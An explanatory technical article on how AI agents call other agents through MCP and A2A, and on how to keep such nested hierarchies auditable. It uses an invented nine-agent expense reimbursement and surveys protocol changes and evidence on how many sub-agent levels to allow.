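# Nested AI agent hierarchies: how agents call other agents through shared protocols, and how to keep them auditable

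## Agents, tools and the protocols that let agents call agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result until it has finished a task. A tool can be a few lines of code that look up the weather, or it can be another agent that runs its own loop and may call further agents. Connecting agents in this way creates a nested hierarchy, in which the top agent deals with the user and the agents below it do parts of the work. Two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), make such hierarchies easy to assemble, even when the agents belong to different companies, but it is much harder to find out afterwards what happened inside one.

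### The agent loop and a single tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, executes the tool calls in that text and enforces permissions. At the start of a run, the harness fills the model's context window (the text the model can take into account) with instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model then produces either an answer or a request to call one of the tools with particular arguments. If it requests a call, the harness makes the call, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces an answer. Since the model can reach a database or a bank account only through the harness, the harness is the obvious place to set limits and keep records.

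The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) illustrates a tool call with a weather service. The AI application requests a list of available tools from a server. The server returns a tool named `get_weather`, a one-sentence description, and a schema, which formally defines the tool's input (here, a city name or zip code). The model selects the tool and supplies "New York". The application sends the tool name and argument to the server, receives a line of text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and passes it to the model. The server also returns some errors as results. If the model requests a departure date in the past, for example, it receives an error message and can correct the date and try again. One user request can therefore lead to several calls, and their number is not fixed in advance.

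### Why a caller cannot tell code from an agent

Before calling a tool, a model has only the tool's definition to rely on. Under the Model Context Protocol, a definition can contain a name, an optional display title, a description, icons, an input schema, an optional output schema, and annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves. No field is designated for specifying whether an ordinary program or an agent does the work. A developer may mention an agent in the free-text description but does not have to. Annotations are not reliable evidence either, because applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

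In *Tools*, Cloudflare's guide for developers who build MCP servers on its platform, a tool consists of a name, a description, an input schema and a handler, which is the function the server runs when a call arrives. The guide's simplest handler adds two numbers. A developer could replace that line of arithmetic with code that starts an agent, without changing the name, description or schema. The handler stays on the server, and the caller receives its result.

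Microsoft teaches developers this substitution as a technique called "agents as tools". According to its documentation, calling an inner agent is no different for the outer agent from calling `get_weather()`. In its example, a user asks for a flight to Paris and an expense claim. The outer agent calls a travel-booking agent with the words "Book a flight to Paris". That inner agent uses its own tools to search for flights and book one, then returns a sentence with the flight number and the price, $450. The outer agent passes both to an expense-filing agent, then tells the user that the job is complete. The outer agent never receives the search results, the rejected flights or any failed attempts.

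Splitting work among agents gives each one a short list of tools and a narrow brief. This helps because, according to Microsoft, models choose better among a handful of well-described tools than among dozens, and instructions that cover travel, expenses and calendars at once give a model too many roles. But the outer agent's model decides when to delegate, so a vague description of an agent can send a task to the wrong agent or to none.

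A conventional web service may call ten others without its users knowing, but engineers can read its code and work out which calls a request could trigger and in what order. With an agent, they can list the tools it can use, but the model decides the order, number and arguments of the calls during the run. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a move from deterministic software services to services that plan, remember and delegate. An auditor of such a service needs a record of the particular run, because the source code no longer determines what the run did.

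### MCP and A2A

MCP came first. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the company released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says it was needed because every new data source required its own custom connection to every AI product. Connecting ten applications to twenty data sources could take 200 connectors, whereas thirty implementations are enough with a shared protocol. An application, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the host, runs one or more clients that send requests to servers offering tools and data. Since a revision of July 2026, each request has been self-contained. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had co-founded under the Linux Foundation. More than 10,000 public MCP servers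 were active by then, according to Anthropic's own count in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

Google launched A2A in April 2025 to let agents work with other agents. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, distinguish a client agent, which formulates a task, from a remote agent, which carries it out. The client agent chooses a remote agent by reading its agent card, a published description of what it can do. Both agents can follow the task's status, the task may last for hours or days, and its output is called an artifact. The designers wanted agents to collaborate "without limiting an agent to a 'tool'", and they presented A2A as a complement to MCP. Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation two months after the launch (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to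 Linux Foundation*). The first stable version followed in March 2026, and Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, warns that nearly all guides from 2025, including his own, now contain incorrect technical details. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

The usual summary, repeated in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), is that MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A connects independent agents. This correctly describes their purposes, but agents can also sit behind MCP, so a company that uses only MCP may well be calling agents. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) distinguish the protocols by the kind of interaction, not by the code behind the address. In their example, a restaurant manager's agent reads the restaurant's own stock system through MCP and orders a missing ingredient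 from supplier agents through A2A, because an order may take several turns, with a substitute offered if the ingredient is unavailable. Yet the same system can offer both interfaces, and they add that a simple skill of an A2A agent could appear as an MCP tool.

A2A removes part of the uncertainty, since the remote party presents itself as an agent. By design, however, it lets that agent remain opaque, meaning that the caller receives its output but not its reasoning, tool calls or sub-agents. Xiong and colleagues note that this lets companies sell an agent's work without exposing its prompts and plans, but they argue that opacity also makes systems harder to debug, results harder to verify and liability harder to assign. Their argument is architectural and based on documents rather than measurements, but it is consistent with how the flight example works. When one company runs both the outer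 and the inner agent, its engineers can record what the inner agent does, even though the outer agent receives only the final text. If another company runs the inner agent, those engineers depend on what that company chooses to record and share.

### Levels, depth and fan-out

The root agent, at level 0, is the agent that the user addresses. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls. Depth is the number of agent-to-agent handovers between the root agent and the lowest agent, and fan-out is the number of sub-agents that one agent calls. Calls to ordinary tools don't count toward either number.

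Huawei's phone assistant Celia, for example, can hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps over A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The depth is 1 if the app's agent calls no other agent and 2 if it calls one, but the phone may not show which.

It takes both depth and fan-out to describe a hierarchy. A root agent that calls thirty sub-agents has a large fan-out but a depth of only 1. It is expensive to run, but every result comes straight back to the agent that the user addressed. A chain of four agents has a fan-out of 1 at each step and a depth of 3, and the lowest agent's work passes through two intermediaries before it reaches the root. When each agent calls several others, the total number of agents rises quickly with depth. With a fan-out of 3 at every level, a hierarchy has 4 agents at depth 1, 13 at depth 2, and 40 at depth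 3.

### A travel reimbursement with nine agents

In an invented example, an employee returns from a business trip, gives 12 receipts to the assistant her employer provides, and asks for her money back. The employer buys expense handling from a finance supplier, which buys fraud checks from another vendor. Any payment above €1,500 needs the manager's approval.

| Level | Agents | Who runs them | What each one calls |
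|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 assistant | Employer | The expense agent |
| 1 | 1 expense agent | Finance supplier | 3 receipt agents and the payment agent |
| 2 | 3 receipt agents | Finance supplier | 1 fraud-check agent each |
| 2 | 1 payment agent | Finance supplier | The bank's payment tool |
| 3 | 3 fraud-check agents | Fraud-check vendor | No other agent |

The assistant sends the claim to the expense agent, which gives four receipts to each of the three receipt agents. Each receipt agent reads the dates and amounts and has its fraud-check agent check whether any of the receipts look forged. The fraud-check agents, at level 3, return their verdicts to the receipt agents, at level 2, which send them to the expense agent with the amounts. The expense agent adds up what is payable and instructs the payment agent, which calls the bank's tool. The payment agent then sends a confirmation back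 to the employee through the expense agent and the assistant.

That makes nine agents at a depth of 3, with a maximum fan-out of 4. The bank is the fourth organisation, but it provides a tool rather than an agent. Eight handovers connect the nine agents. Four of these cross between companies, one from the employer to the supplier and three from the supplier to the fraud-check vendor. The payment order to the bank is a fifth crossing between companies.

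None of the four organisations can draw the table from its own records alone. The employer has a record of one call to something named, say, `process_expenses`, and one answer. The supplier can record its own five agents and the requests it sends out, but it cannot see how the fraud-check vendor reaches a verdict. That vendor has three requests about receipts and may not know which employer they concern. The bank has a payment order from the supplier.

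### What an auditor will ask

An auditor who later checks this reimbursement will want to know who carried it out, who allowed it, and what it cost.

If the bank pays out on a forged hotel bill, the receipt agent may have misread the bill, the fraud-check agent may have passed it, or the expense agent may have received a warning and left it out of its total. All three faults produce the same confirmation at level 0, so the confirmation doesn't show which agent was at fault. The protocol does not fill this gap by itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents of their in-house assistant behind A2A. They found that the protocol carries too little information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. This is one team's experience, and the team would still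 choose A2A again.

*Who allowed it?* The employee asked for the money, but the supplier's payment agent gave the order to the bank. The request was handed over twice in between, and Eon's team found that A2A does not carry the identity of the person asking. The employer set the €1,500 rule, but the money leaves at level 2 in another company's system, so the rule has to reach that system too. Microsoft points out that an inner agent does not automatically inherit the outer agent's conversation; the caller communicates with it through the arguments of the call. If the assistant's request contains the receipts but not the limit, and nobody has built the limit into the supplier's system, the payment agent has no rule to apply.

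The cost of processing the claim is harder to work out than the sum on the employee's bank statement. Nine agents ran language models to produce that sum, possibly nine different ones, since a builder can give each agent the model that suits its job. Microsoft warns that every delegation is a full agent run, with its own model calls and perhaps tool calls, so the time taken adds up through the levels. The charges add up too. The fraud-check vendor may bill the supplier for three checks, and the supplier may bill the employer for one claim. The employer's invoice would then have a single line for the work of eight agents that the employer does not run.

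## Connecting one agent to another as a tool

How much the employer can find out about those eight agents depends partly on how its developers connected the assistant to the first of them. A developer can run a second agent inside the same harness, call it through an MCP server, or reach it over A2A. MCP also has a feature called sampling, which is being phased out, that lets a server run an agent on the caller's model. In each case, the calling model selects a tool or an agent by its description and writes a request in much the same way. The messages that follow differ, and they determine where the second model runs, who holds the keys, and how much the caller can record.

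### A sub-agent inside the same harness

An agent can call a sub-agent in the same harness without a network protocol. This is the "agents as tools" technique from the flight example, which Microsoft describes as the lightest way to combine agents. When the outer agent's model requests the inner agent, the harness starts a second loop with a fresh context window containing the inner agent's instructions and the text of the request. The whole exchange consists of one function call and one return value.

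In the reimbursement, the finance supplier connects its own five agents this way. The expense agent's model calls a function, say `check_receipts`, three times with four receipts each, and gets back three short lists of amounts and verdicts. Later it calls `pay_claim` with a total and an account number.

The supplier can follow all the steps in between because one program handles every model call and tool call the five agents make. Microsoft refers developers who want to follow an inner agent to tracing, which records each operation. The same program holds the keys for all five agents. Only the payment agent should be able to reach the bank, but no login or company boundary separates it from the receipt agents, so the supplier's code has to keep the bank key away from them.

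### An agent behind an MCP server

To offer an agent to other programs, a developer can put it behind an MCP server as a tool. The caller's client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, the server starts the agent, and the response carries the agent's final answer. Shortened to its essentials, the assistant's call to the expense agent might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
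Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: process_expenses

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "process_expenses",
            "arguments": {"trip": "Lisbon, September",
                          "receipts": ["hotel.pdf", "taxi.pdf"]}}}
```

The headers repeat the method and the tool's name so that a gateway, a program that inspects and forwards traffic, can route or count calls without reading their content. The employer's gateway can therefore count calls to `process_expenses`, but not the agents that run as a result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients should also include their name and version with each request, and servers should include theirs with each result. These fields identify only the software at the two ends of a call. If the bank offers its payment tool over MCP, its server receives the name of the supplier's software, but these fields don't identify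 the employer's assistant or the employee.

An agent that works through twelve receipts may take minutes, and a plain call keeps the connection open the whole time. Many clients and network intermediaries impose timeouts that make this impractical beyond a few seconds, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. MCP's optional Tasks extension avoids the problem by having the server immediately return an identifier, which the client uses to follow the work.

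| Message | Sender | Content in the reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| `tools/call` | Employer's client | The tool name and the receipts |
| Task handle, in reply | Supplier's server | A task ID, the status `working`, a lifetime and a suggested interval between status requests |
| `tasks/get` | Employer's client | The task ID; the reply gives the current status and, at the end, the result |
| `tasks/update` | Employer's client | Answers to questions that the server attached to the status, such as a missing date |
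| `tasks/cancel` | Employer's client | The task ID, as a request to stop |

The client declares in each request that it can accept handles, but the server decides case by case whether to return one. The same tool may return a direct result for one receipt and a handle for twelve, so the client has to support both.

A task's status is `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. Model Context Protocol reserves `failed` for protocol errors, while `completed` includes tool calls whose result reports an error. If the expense agent gives up because the receipts are unreadable, the task can still end as `completed`. An auditor who counts completed tasks as successful claims will therefore overcount them.

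Besides its status, a task carries timestamps and an optional free-text message, in which the supplier can report, for example, "checking receipts for forgery". The task has no field for sub-agents. The server may delete a task after a limited lifetime, so an employer that wants to keep the evidence must store its own copy. The employer must also store the task IDs, because clients can no longer list their tasks as they could in an earlier, experimental version of the extension.

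The server must acknowledge a `tasks/cancel` request, but it does not have to stop the work, and the task may still finish normally afterward. If the employee withdraws her claim while the payment agent is already running, the acknowledgement shows only that the supplier received the request.

### A remote agent over A2A

An A2A exchange begins with the agent card, which the remote agent's operator publishes at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card lists the agent's name, description and skills, the addresses and transport formats at which it accepts requests, and the ways to log in. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents these fields and marks the name and description as mandatory, but not the provider, the organisation that offers the agent. The caller may therefore have to identify that organisation some other way.

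Ghumare's guide describes a planning agent that asks a vendor's routing agent for a route without tolls from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport. The planner's client fetches the card, chooses the first listed transport format that it supports, and sends the request as a message. The vendor's agent opens a task, and the client receives the task's ID, one or more status updates, the route as an artifact, and then a status that ends the task. The task keeps its state, history and artifacts under one ID. A separate context ID lets the client continue the same conversation in later tasks.

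A2A defines more task states than MCP's Tasks extension. An A2A task can be submitted or working, can pause for input or a login, and can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The MCP extension has no equivalent of `rejected` or the pause for a login. If the fraud-check vendor declines a receipt in a language it doesn't handle, A2A can record the task as `rejected`, but an MCP server would have to explain the refusal in the text of a result or an error.

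By default, the client's call doesn't return until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare suspects this default causes many complaints about agents timing out at a gateway. A client can instead ask for an immediate reply and follow the task by checking its status at intervals, keeping a stream open, or registering a web address where the remote agent sends updates.

The remote agent may also reply with a single message instead of creating a task, which makes sense for a quick request. A fraud check on one clear receipt could return "no sign of forgery", with no task ID or states. The supplier then only has a record of the request and that reply. If it wants a task for every check, it has to arrange that with the vendor, because A2A leaves the choice to the remote agent.

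The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the opacity of remote agents, which it calls "opaque execution", among its principles. According to Ghumare, this opacity covers the remote agent's memory and model. An agent that passes the whole task to another agent can therefore look exactly like one that does the work itself.

### Sampling: an agent on the caller's model

In all the connections so far, whoever operates the second agent also supplies its model. Sampling reverses this. The server sends a prompt to the client, the client runs it on its own model, and the server receives the output. In Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the worked example is a question about the weather in Paris and London:

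1. The client calls a tool on the server.
2. The server replies that it needs a model's output, and attaches the question and the definition of a weather tool.
3. The client runs its model, which requests the weather tool for both cities, and sends these requests to the server.
4. The server looks up the weather and returns the whole conversation so far, including the results, for another run of the model.
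5. The client's model writes a summary, and the server uses it to finish the original call.

This splits an agent loop between the server and the client. The server supplies the instructions and runs the tools, while the client supplies the model, so the server needs no key for a model provider. The client also makes the final choice of model. A server can name a preferred model and rate the importance of cost, speed and intelligence from 0 to 1, but the client may substitute another company's model. The client may also change or ignore the server's instructions to the model without telling the server. A person should be able to see each request and refuse it.

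Sampling lets an auditor see more than usual of another company's agent. If the supplier built its expense agent on sampling, every prompt, every tool request and every tool result that the supplier feeds back to the model would pass through the employer's client, and the employer could keep them all. The employer would still not see how the supplier's tools produced those results, and one of those tools could be another agent with its own model. The supplier might object, since the employer would receive the prompts that make up much of the supplier's product.

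### What the July 2026 revision changed for nesting

The largest revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out in final form on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It replaced lasting two-way connections with separate requests and responses, mainly so that companies could run MCP servers on ordinary web infrastructure. The change also affects agents that call other agents.

Before the revision, a client opened a session with a server and attached the session's ID to every later request. The revised protocol has no sessions. If a server needs to connect two calls, it returns an identifier in a result, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a preview of the revision, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns a `basket_id`, and a second tool takes that ID to add an item. In the reimbursement, the expense agent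 would return a claim number, and the assistant would send it back if the employee found a thirteenth receipt the next day.

This helps auditors because the link between the two calls is now in the arguments, where any log of the calls will capture it. The protocol's developers also report, without giving measurements, that it works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to the next. But each identifier is valid only between a caller and whatever it calls directly, so the claim number reaches the fraud-check vendor only if the receipt agent passes it on.

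The revision also removed the option of resuming a response after the connection breaks, so the client must send the request again with a new ID. This is harmless for a weather lookup, but repeating a call to an agent can start a second complete run, and in this hierarchy that run ends in a payment. The supplier's server has to recognise the duplicate, or the employee may get her money twice. A task handle reduces the danger, because a client that already has the task ID can ask for the status again after losing the connection. The employer cannot insist on a handle, because only the server chooses when to create a task. The employer should settle this with the supplier before connecting to any agent that can spend money or change data.

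The way servers ask questions has also changed. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that a server could previously send the client a request while the original call stayed open. Under the new pattern, the server ends the exchange with a result marked `input_required`, which contains its questions and, optionally, a string recording its progress. The client collects the answers and resends the original call with them and any progress string, unchanged. A server may ask questions only while it is processing a client's request, so every question belongs to a call the client made.

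A server can put questions only to its direct client, so a question from level 3 reaches the employee only if the agents in between relay it. To avoid restarting its agent from the beginning, the server also has to save the half-finished run or put enough into the string to rebuild it. A log of requests shows one piece of work as two or more calls with different IDs. The string that connects them doesn't help the caller, because Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* forbids clients to read it. Within a task, the record is tidier because questions and answers travel through `tasks/get` and `tasks/update` under a single task ID.

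The revision also deprecated sampling and logging. Both still work, but new software should not adopt them. They could be removed as early as the first revision on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). Under the new revision, sampling no longer has a separate request and is available only inside `input_required` results, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers.

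*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives the reasons for deprecating sampling. Few clients had implemented it since it appeared in November 2024, partly because a correct version needs human approval, a way to select models, security checks and support for tool loops. Sampling also gave servers access to the client's model, which they could use to plant hostile instructions or extract data. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) adds that this reverse dependency made it harder to reason about who trusts whom. Van Gent suggests that servers call model providers directly, which gives them full control over the model and its settings.

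He expects the change to improve security on balance, which is plausible for the client's own exposure. His proposal doesn't consider the visibility a caller loses. Once the supplier calls a model provider directly, its agents' prompts and tool requests no longer pass through the caller's client, and the model provider bills the supplier instead of the caller. Few clients supported sampling, so most callers never had this visibility in practice, but MCP offers no other way for a caller to see the inner loop of another company's agent.

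MCP's logging feature had let a server send structured messages, such as "fraud check started", to the client during a call. In its place, Van Gent recommends ordinary program output for servers on the same machine and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, for other servers. MCP now also documents fields that carry a trace identifier from one system to the next. These are better tools for engineers, but a sub-agent's log no longer reaches the caller through the protocol, so the two operators have to arrange to share it.

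### Second-order servers

Suppose the expense agent needs to compare the dates on the hotel bill with the employee's calendar. The employee has already approved the assistant's connection to the calendar through an MCP server. The expense agent cannot use that connection, because MCP lets a client call a server's tools but not the reverse. The supplier therefore needs its own access token (a string that proves permission) for the calendar, and the employee has to approve a second connection. If the agent also needs to check her email for booking confirmations, she has to approve a third.

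The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP's Missing Half* summarises a talk in which Jerome Swannack, an engineer at Anthropic who worked on MCP, described this problem. An ordinary server connects a client to an outside system such as a calendar. Swannack's "second-order server" would connect a client to the client's other servers. His main example is a research agent that needs Slack, email, calendar and documents. To build it today, a developer must send the user through a separate login for each service or store the keys for all of them in the agent's server. The tokens end up in many places, and an auditor has to find every copy that an attacker could steal.

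Swannack's remedy is a symmetric MCP, in which clients also offer a list of tools and accept calls. The expense agent would send its calendar request to the employer's client. The client would check whether the supplier may see the calendar, forward the request with its own token, and return the dates. The supplier would never hold a token for the calendar. Swannack built a prototype with a permission screen where the user chose the servers each second-order server could reach. There, an agent server could call a server for running code, and that server could call everything else.

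The employer would also gain a single record of every time the supplier's agent used the employee's accounts. The record would include only calls that pass through the client, so it would omit the supplier's receipt agents and the fraud-check vendor, which the supplier calls directly.

MCP doesn't work this way, partly because its developers concentrated on connecting applications to outside systems, and Swannack found an early version of the protocol hard to extend in this direction. Two-way connections are also difficult to build and to operate at scale, and their place in MCP is contentious. The client would also have to route calls between servers and decide which server may use which permission, and a badly configured client could expose too much. Swannack replies that developers already have this complexity, spread across a dozen servers that each hold tokens and do their own routing.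 A talk and a prototype cannot settle whether one powerful client is easier to secure than many servers with tokens, but the single client has a clear advantage for auditing.

The July revision moved MCP further away from two-way connections. A server can still get something from the client by returning an `input_required` result, and in principle it could send the client a tool call the same way. MCP defines no such request, but developers could try adding one as an extension. The foundation's summary leaves open whether two-way communication between agents belongs in MCP.

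### Stacking servers behind one name

Other proposals instead combine many servers into one. Abbott (2026) models the *MCP Aggregation Protocol (MCP-AX)* on AgentX, a 1990s protocol for managing network equipment. An MCP-AX aggregator is a server that combines the tools of several other servers into a single list. The client sends each call to the aggregator over ordinary MCP, and the aggregator forwards it to the right server. An aggregator can also register with a higher aggregator. The draft sets no limit on depth and recommends that implementations support at least eight levels. It requires them to reject loops, in which an aggregator would end up below itself.

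Each level adds a part to the tool's name, so a fraud check two levels down might appear as `finance.fraud.check_receipt`. The aggregators must also report the number of levels. Abbott describes the hierarchy as otherwise opaque to the client, but neither MCP nor A2A provides this much information. The name and the number of levels describe servers rather than agents, so neither changes if the server at the bottom starts an agent that calls three more over A2A.

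Abbott and Swannack disagree on credentials. Swannack would keep the tokens in the client, which would use them on behalf of the servers. Abbott forbids passing credentials from one level to the next and requires a fresh login at each, so that a stolen token works for only one step. But under his approach the employee's permission does not carry past the first level, and the systems below have to rely on the aggregator above them.

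MCP-AX is an independent, experimental draft, not a standard. Abbott submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The May 2026 version expires on 5 November 2026 unless he publishes a new one. Builders can borrow ideas from it, such as the check for loops, but other companies' software may not support it.

### The four connections compared

The table sets out the differences for a caller and a second agent. "Operator" means the company that runs the agent in question.

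| Connection | What the caller sees | Who holds the credentials | Who runs the model | Can the caller learn that further agents exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same harness | The calling model sees the final answer; the operator can record every step | The shared harness | The operator of both agents | Yes, from its own code and records |
| MCP server | The result, or a task's status and result | The caller has access to the server; the server's operator holds the keys for everything behind it | The server's operator | Only if the server's operator discloses it |
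| A2A | The agent card, messages, task states and artifacts | The caller has access to the remote agent; its operator holds the keys for everything behind it | The remote agent's operator | It knows that the remote party is an agent, but learns of others only if the operator discloses them |
| MCP sampling (deprecated) | Every prompt sent to its model, the tool requests, and the tool results returned to the model | The caller holds the key for the model; the server holds the keys for its tools | The caller | It sees the loop that runs on its own model, but not agents behind the server's tools |

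The reimbursement uses several of these. The assistant calls the expense agent through MCP and receives a task handle. The expense agent calls the receipt agents and the payment agent inside the supplier's harness, and each receipt agent calls its fraud-check agent over A2A. The employer can see one of the eight handovers, from the outside. The supplier can record both ends of four others, and for the three fraud checks it has the vendor's agent card, the task states and the verdicts.

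The employer could ask the supplier to offer the expense agent over A2A instead. The employer would then know from the agent card that it was using an agent, and would receive the result as an artifact attached to a task. It would still depend on the supplier to tell it about the other seven agents.

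## Deciding how many levels to allow

The travel reimbursement reached a depth of 3 as each company made its own arrangements, without anyone choosing the total. But the supplier chose to put receipt agents between its expense agent and the fraud checks, when it could have let the expense agent read the receipts itself. A builder faces the same choice at every level. The available evidence favours starting with one agent and adding a sub-agent only where a test shows that it helps.

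### Reasons to add a level

The usual reason to add a level is to give a subtask a fresh context window. A sub-agent can read a long document and return only the few facts its caller needs. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a sub-agent reads a customer's full order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic finds this separation most effective when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when it is clear what the sub-agent should extract.

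Separate windows also let agents work in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 result from Anthropic's research feature, in which a lead agent with parallel sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The design did especially well on questions that split into several independent searches. The test used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models.

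A sub-agent can also have its own tools. Microsoft's argument for short tool lists applies to sub-agents too, and a short list can restrict an agent as well as focus it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can give a reviewing sub-agent tools to read and search files but not to change them.

These arguments support a first level of sub-agents. A second level makes sense only if one of the arguments applies again inside the subtask. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. The main agent could not have started the verifiers at the outset, because the number of problems is unknown until the reviewer has looked. It could start them afterwards, but then every finding would have to go into the main agent's context window, which the reviewer was supposed to keep clear.

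### Reasons to leave it out

At each handover, the sub-agent receives only a short brief of what the caller knows, and the caller gets back only a short summary of what the sub-agent learned. Suppose the employee photographs the same taxi receipt twice. A single receipt agent that gets both photographs can notice the duplicate. But if the photographs go to two agents, each sees one valid receipt, and only the expense agent can catch the error. It can do so only if the lists it gets back include dates and times as well as amounts.

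In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Anthropic, 2026), Shazal and Koen describe the same problem in online shopping. A customer who returns an item may need an agent that knows the order history, the current basket and the product catalogue. With one sub-agent per subject, the builder has to give several agents access to all three or hand the customer over mid-task. Shazal and Koen say each handover loses information, can use several times as many tokens, and adds seconds of delay.

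Fan-out reduces delay, while depth increases it. Three receipt agents working in parallel finish twelve receipts sooner than one agent would. But the expense agent waits for the receipt agents, which wait for the fraud-check agents, so each additional level adds to the time the slowest receipt takes.

Every sub-agent also needs maintenance. Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026), the Japanese edition of the company's guidance on reducing the number of sub-agents, describes large organisations in which each team builds its own sub-agents. Some end up with hundreds that overlap and have no clear owner. Each team tests its own subtask, and no one is responsible for testing the whole.

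Settings can also pass down the hierarchy unintentionally. In Claude Code, a nested sub-agent runs by default on the model of the agent that started it. If the main agent uses the large model Opus and starts a reviewer on the smaller Haiku, the reviewer's own sub-agents also run on Haiku unless a setting overrides this. A developer who chose a cheap model for a coordinating role may therefore have also chosen it for the detailed work.

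### Folding sub-agents back into the main agent

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), by Diane Sarkis, advises companies to remove many of the sub-agents they have built and move the work of routers, planners and subject specialists into the main agent's loop. The main agent then relies on skills, which are packages of instructions. It sees a short description of each skill and loads the full text only when a task requires it. A tool search loads tool definitions the same way. This provides much of the separation that sub-agents offer, but the main agent already has the whole history of the task when it loads the instructions.

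Anthropic reports that, in comparisons across several customers' systems, a single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" both a team of sub-agents and a single agent with one enormous prompt, and was often cheaper and faster per task. Shazal and Koen, who give no scores, had reported the same comparisons in September with the word "consistently", so the claim became weaker within two months. The most specific published result comes from one unnamed customer, whose single loop ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. That is a reason for another company to run its own test, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

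Anthropic still recommends sub-agents in three situations: when an overfull context window measurably harms a single agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel in windows that the system can discard afterwards, and when a single agent picks the wrong tools or has contradictory instructions. @IT's *「Claude Codeでトークン浪費」の原因 Anthropicが明かす「サブエージェント」5つの使い所と止め所* (2026) reports an earlier rule of thumb for Claude Code, that needing to explore ten or more files or do three or more independent pieces of work is a strong sign that sub-agents may help. Work in which each step needs the full output of the previous one should stay in a single session.

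Shazal and Koen add an exception for subjects that already have a dedicated agent with its own compliance rules, such as a pharmacy service. They suggest the main agent hand over the whole conversation, so the user deals directly with the pharmacy agent until the task is done. This avoids adding a level because no other agent stands between the user and the agent doing the work.

The German trade publication KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) summarises Anthropic's procedure for removing sub-agents. A team first collects about ten sample tasks with known good results. The first sub-agents to remove are those that wait for each other's output, use the same data, or often run together. Before rewriting anything, the team has the main agent call these as tools and keep control of the conversation, which provides a baseline. The team then merges the sub-agents into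 the main agent one at a time. After each step it checks which individual tasks have changed from success to failure, since the average can stay the same when one task improves and another gets worse. It also runs every task several times, because a new fault may not appear in every run. In one of Anthropic's examples, it appeared in only one of two.

The customer-support example shows why each removal should be tested separately. After the merger the agent was faster, but one workflow broke because the main agent answered a question about a delivery date itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist, as it had before. An agent that has to call a specialist may be more likely to look up the answer than one that can reply directly. KIberblick also points out that Anthropic's article promotes its own migration tools, whose benefits nobody has independently confirmed.

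The finance supplier could try this with its three receipt agents. Twelve receipts may well fit in the expense agent's context window. The supplier's ten sample claims should include a duplicate, an unreadable bill and a known forgery. If the expense agent reads the receipts and calls the three fraud-check agents directly, the hierarchy shrinks from nine agents to six and from a depth of 3 to 2. A forgery warning would then reach the expense agent without passing through a receipt agent that might omit it. The supplier cannot merge the fraud-check agents into the expense agent, because another company runs them. It may also want to keep the payment agent separate, even if a single agent performs well, so that the agent reading outside documents has no access to the bank.

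### Controlled comparisons

Customer reports cannot show whether a result came from the design or from better prompts or a bigger budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of design by testing 260 configurations that combined five designs, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks. Every design had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. A team had to divide that budget among its members, while a single agent could use it all on more steps.

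The table gives the average success rate and number of turns over all six sets, and the success rates on three of them. One turn is a step of reasoning and a response.

| Design | How it works | All tasks | Turns | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One loop | 46.6% | 7.2 | 34.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Independent team | Agents work alone and a final step joins their answers | 37.0% | 11.4 | about 55% | 17.0% | 44.4% |
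| Decentralised team | Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 60.9% | 33.2% | 49.4% |
| Centralised team | Agents report to an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 63.1% | 28.2% | 50.6% |
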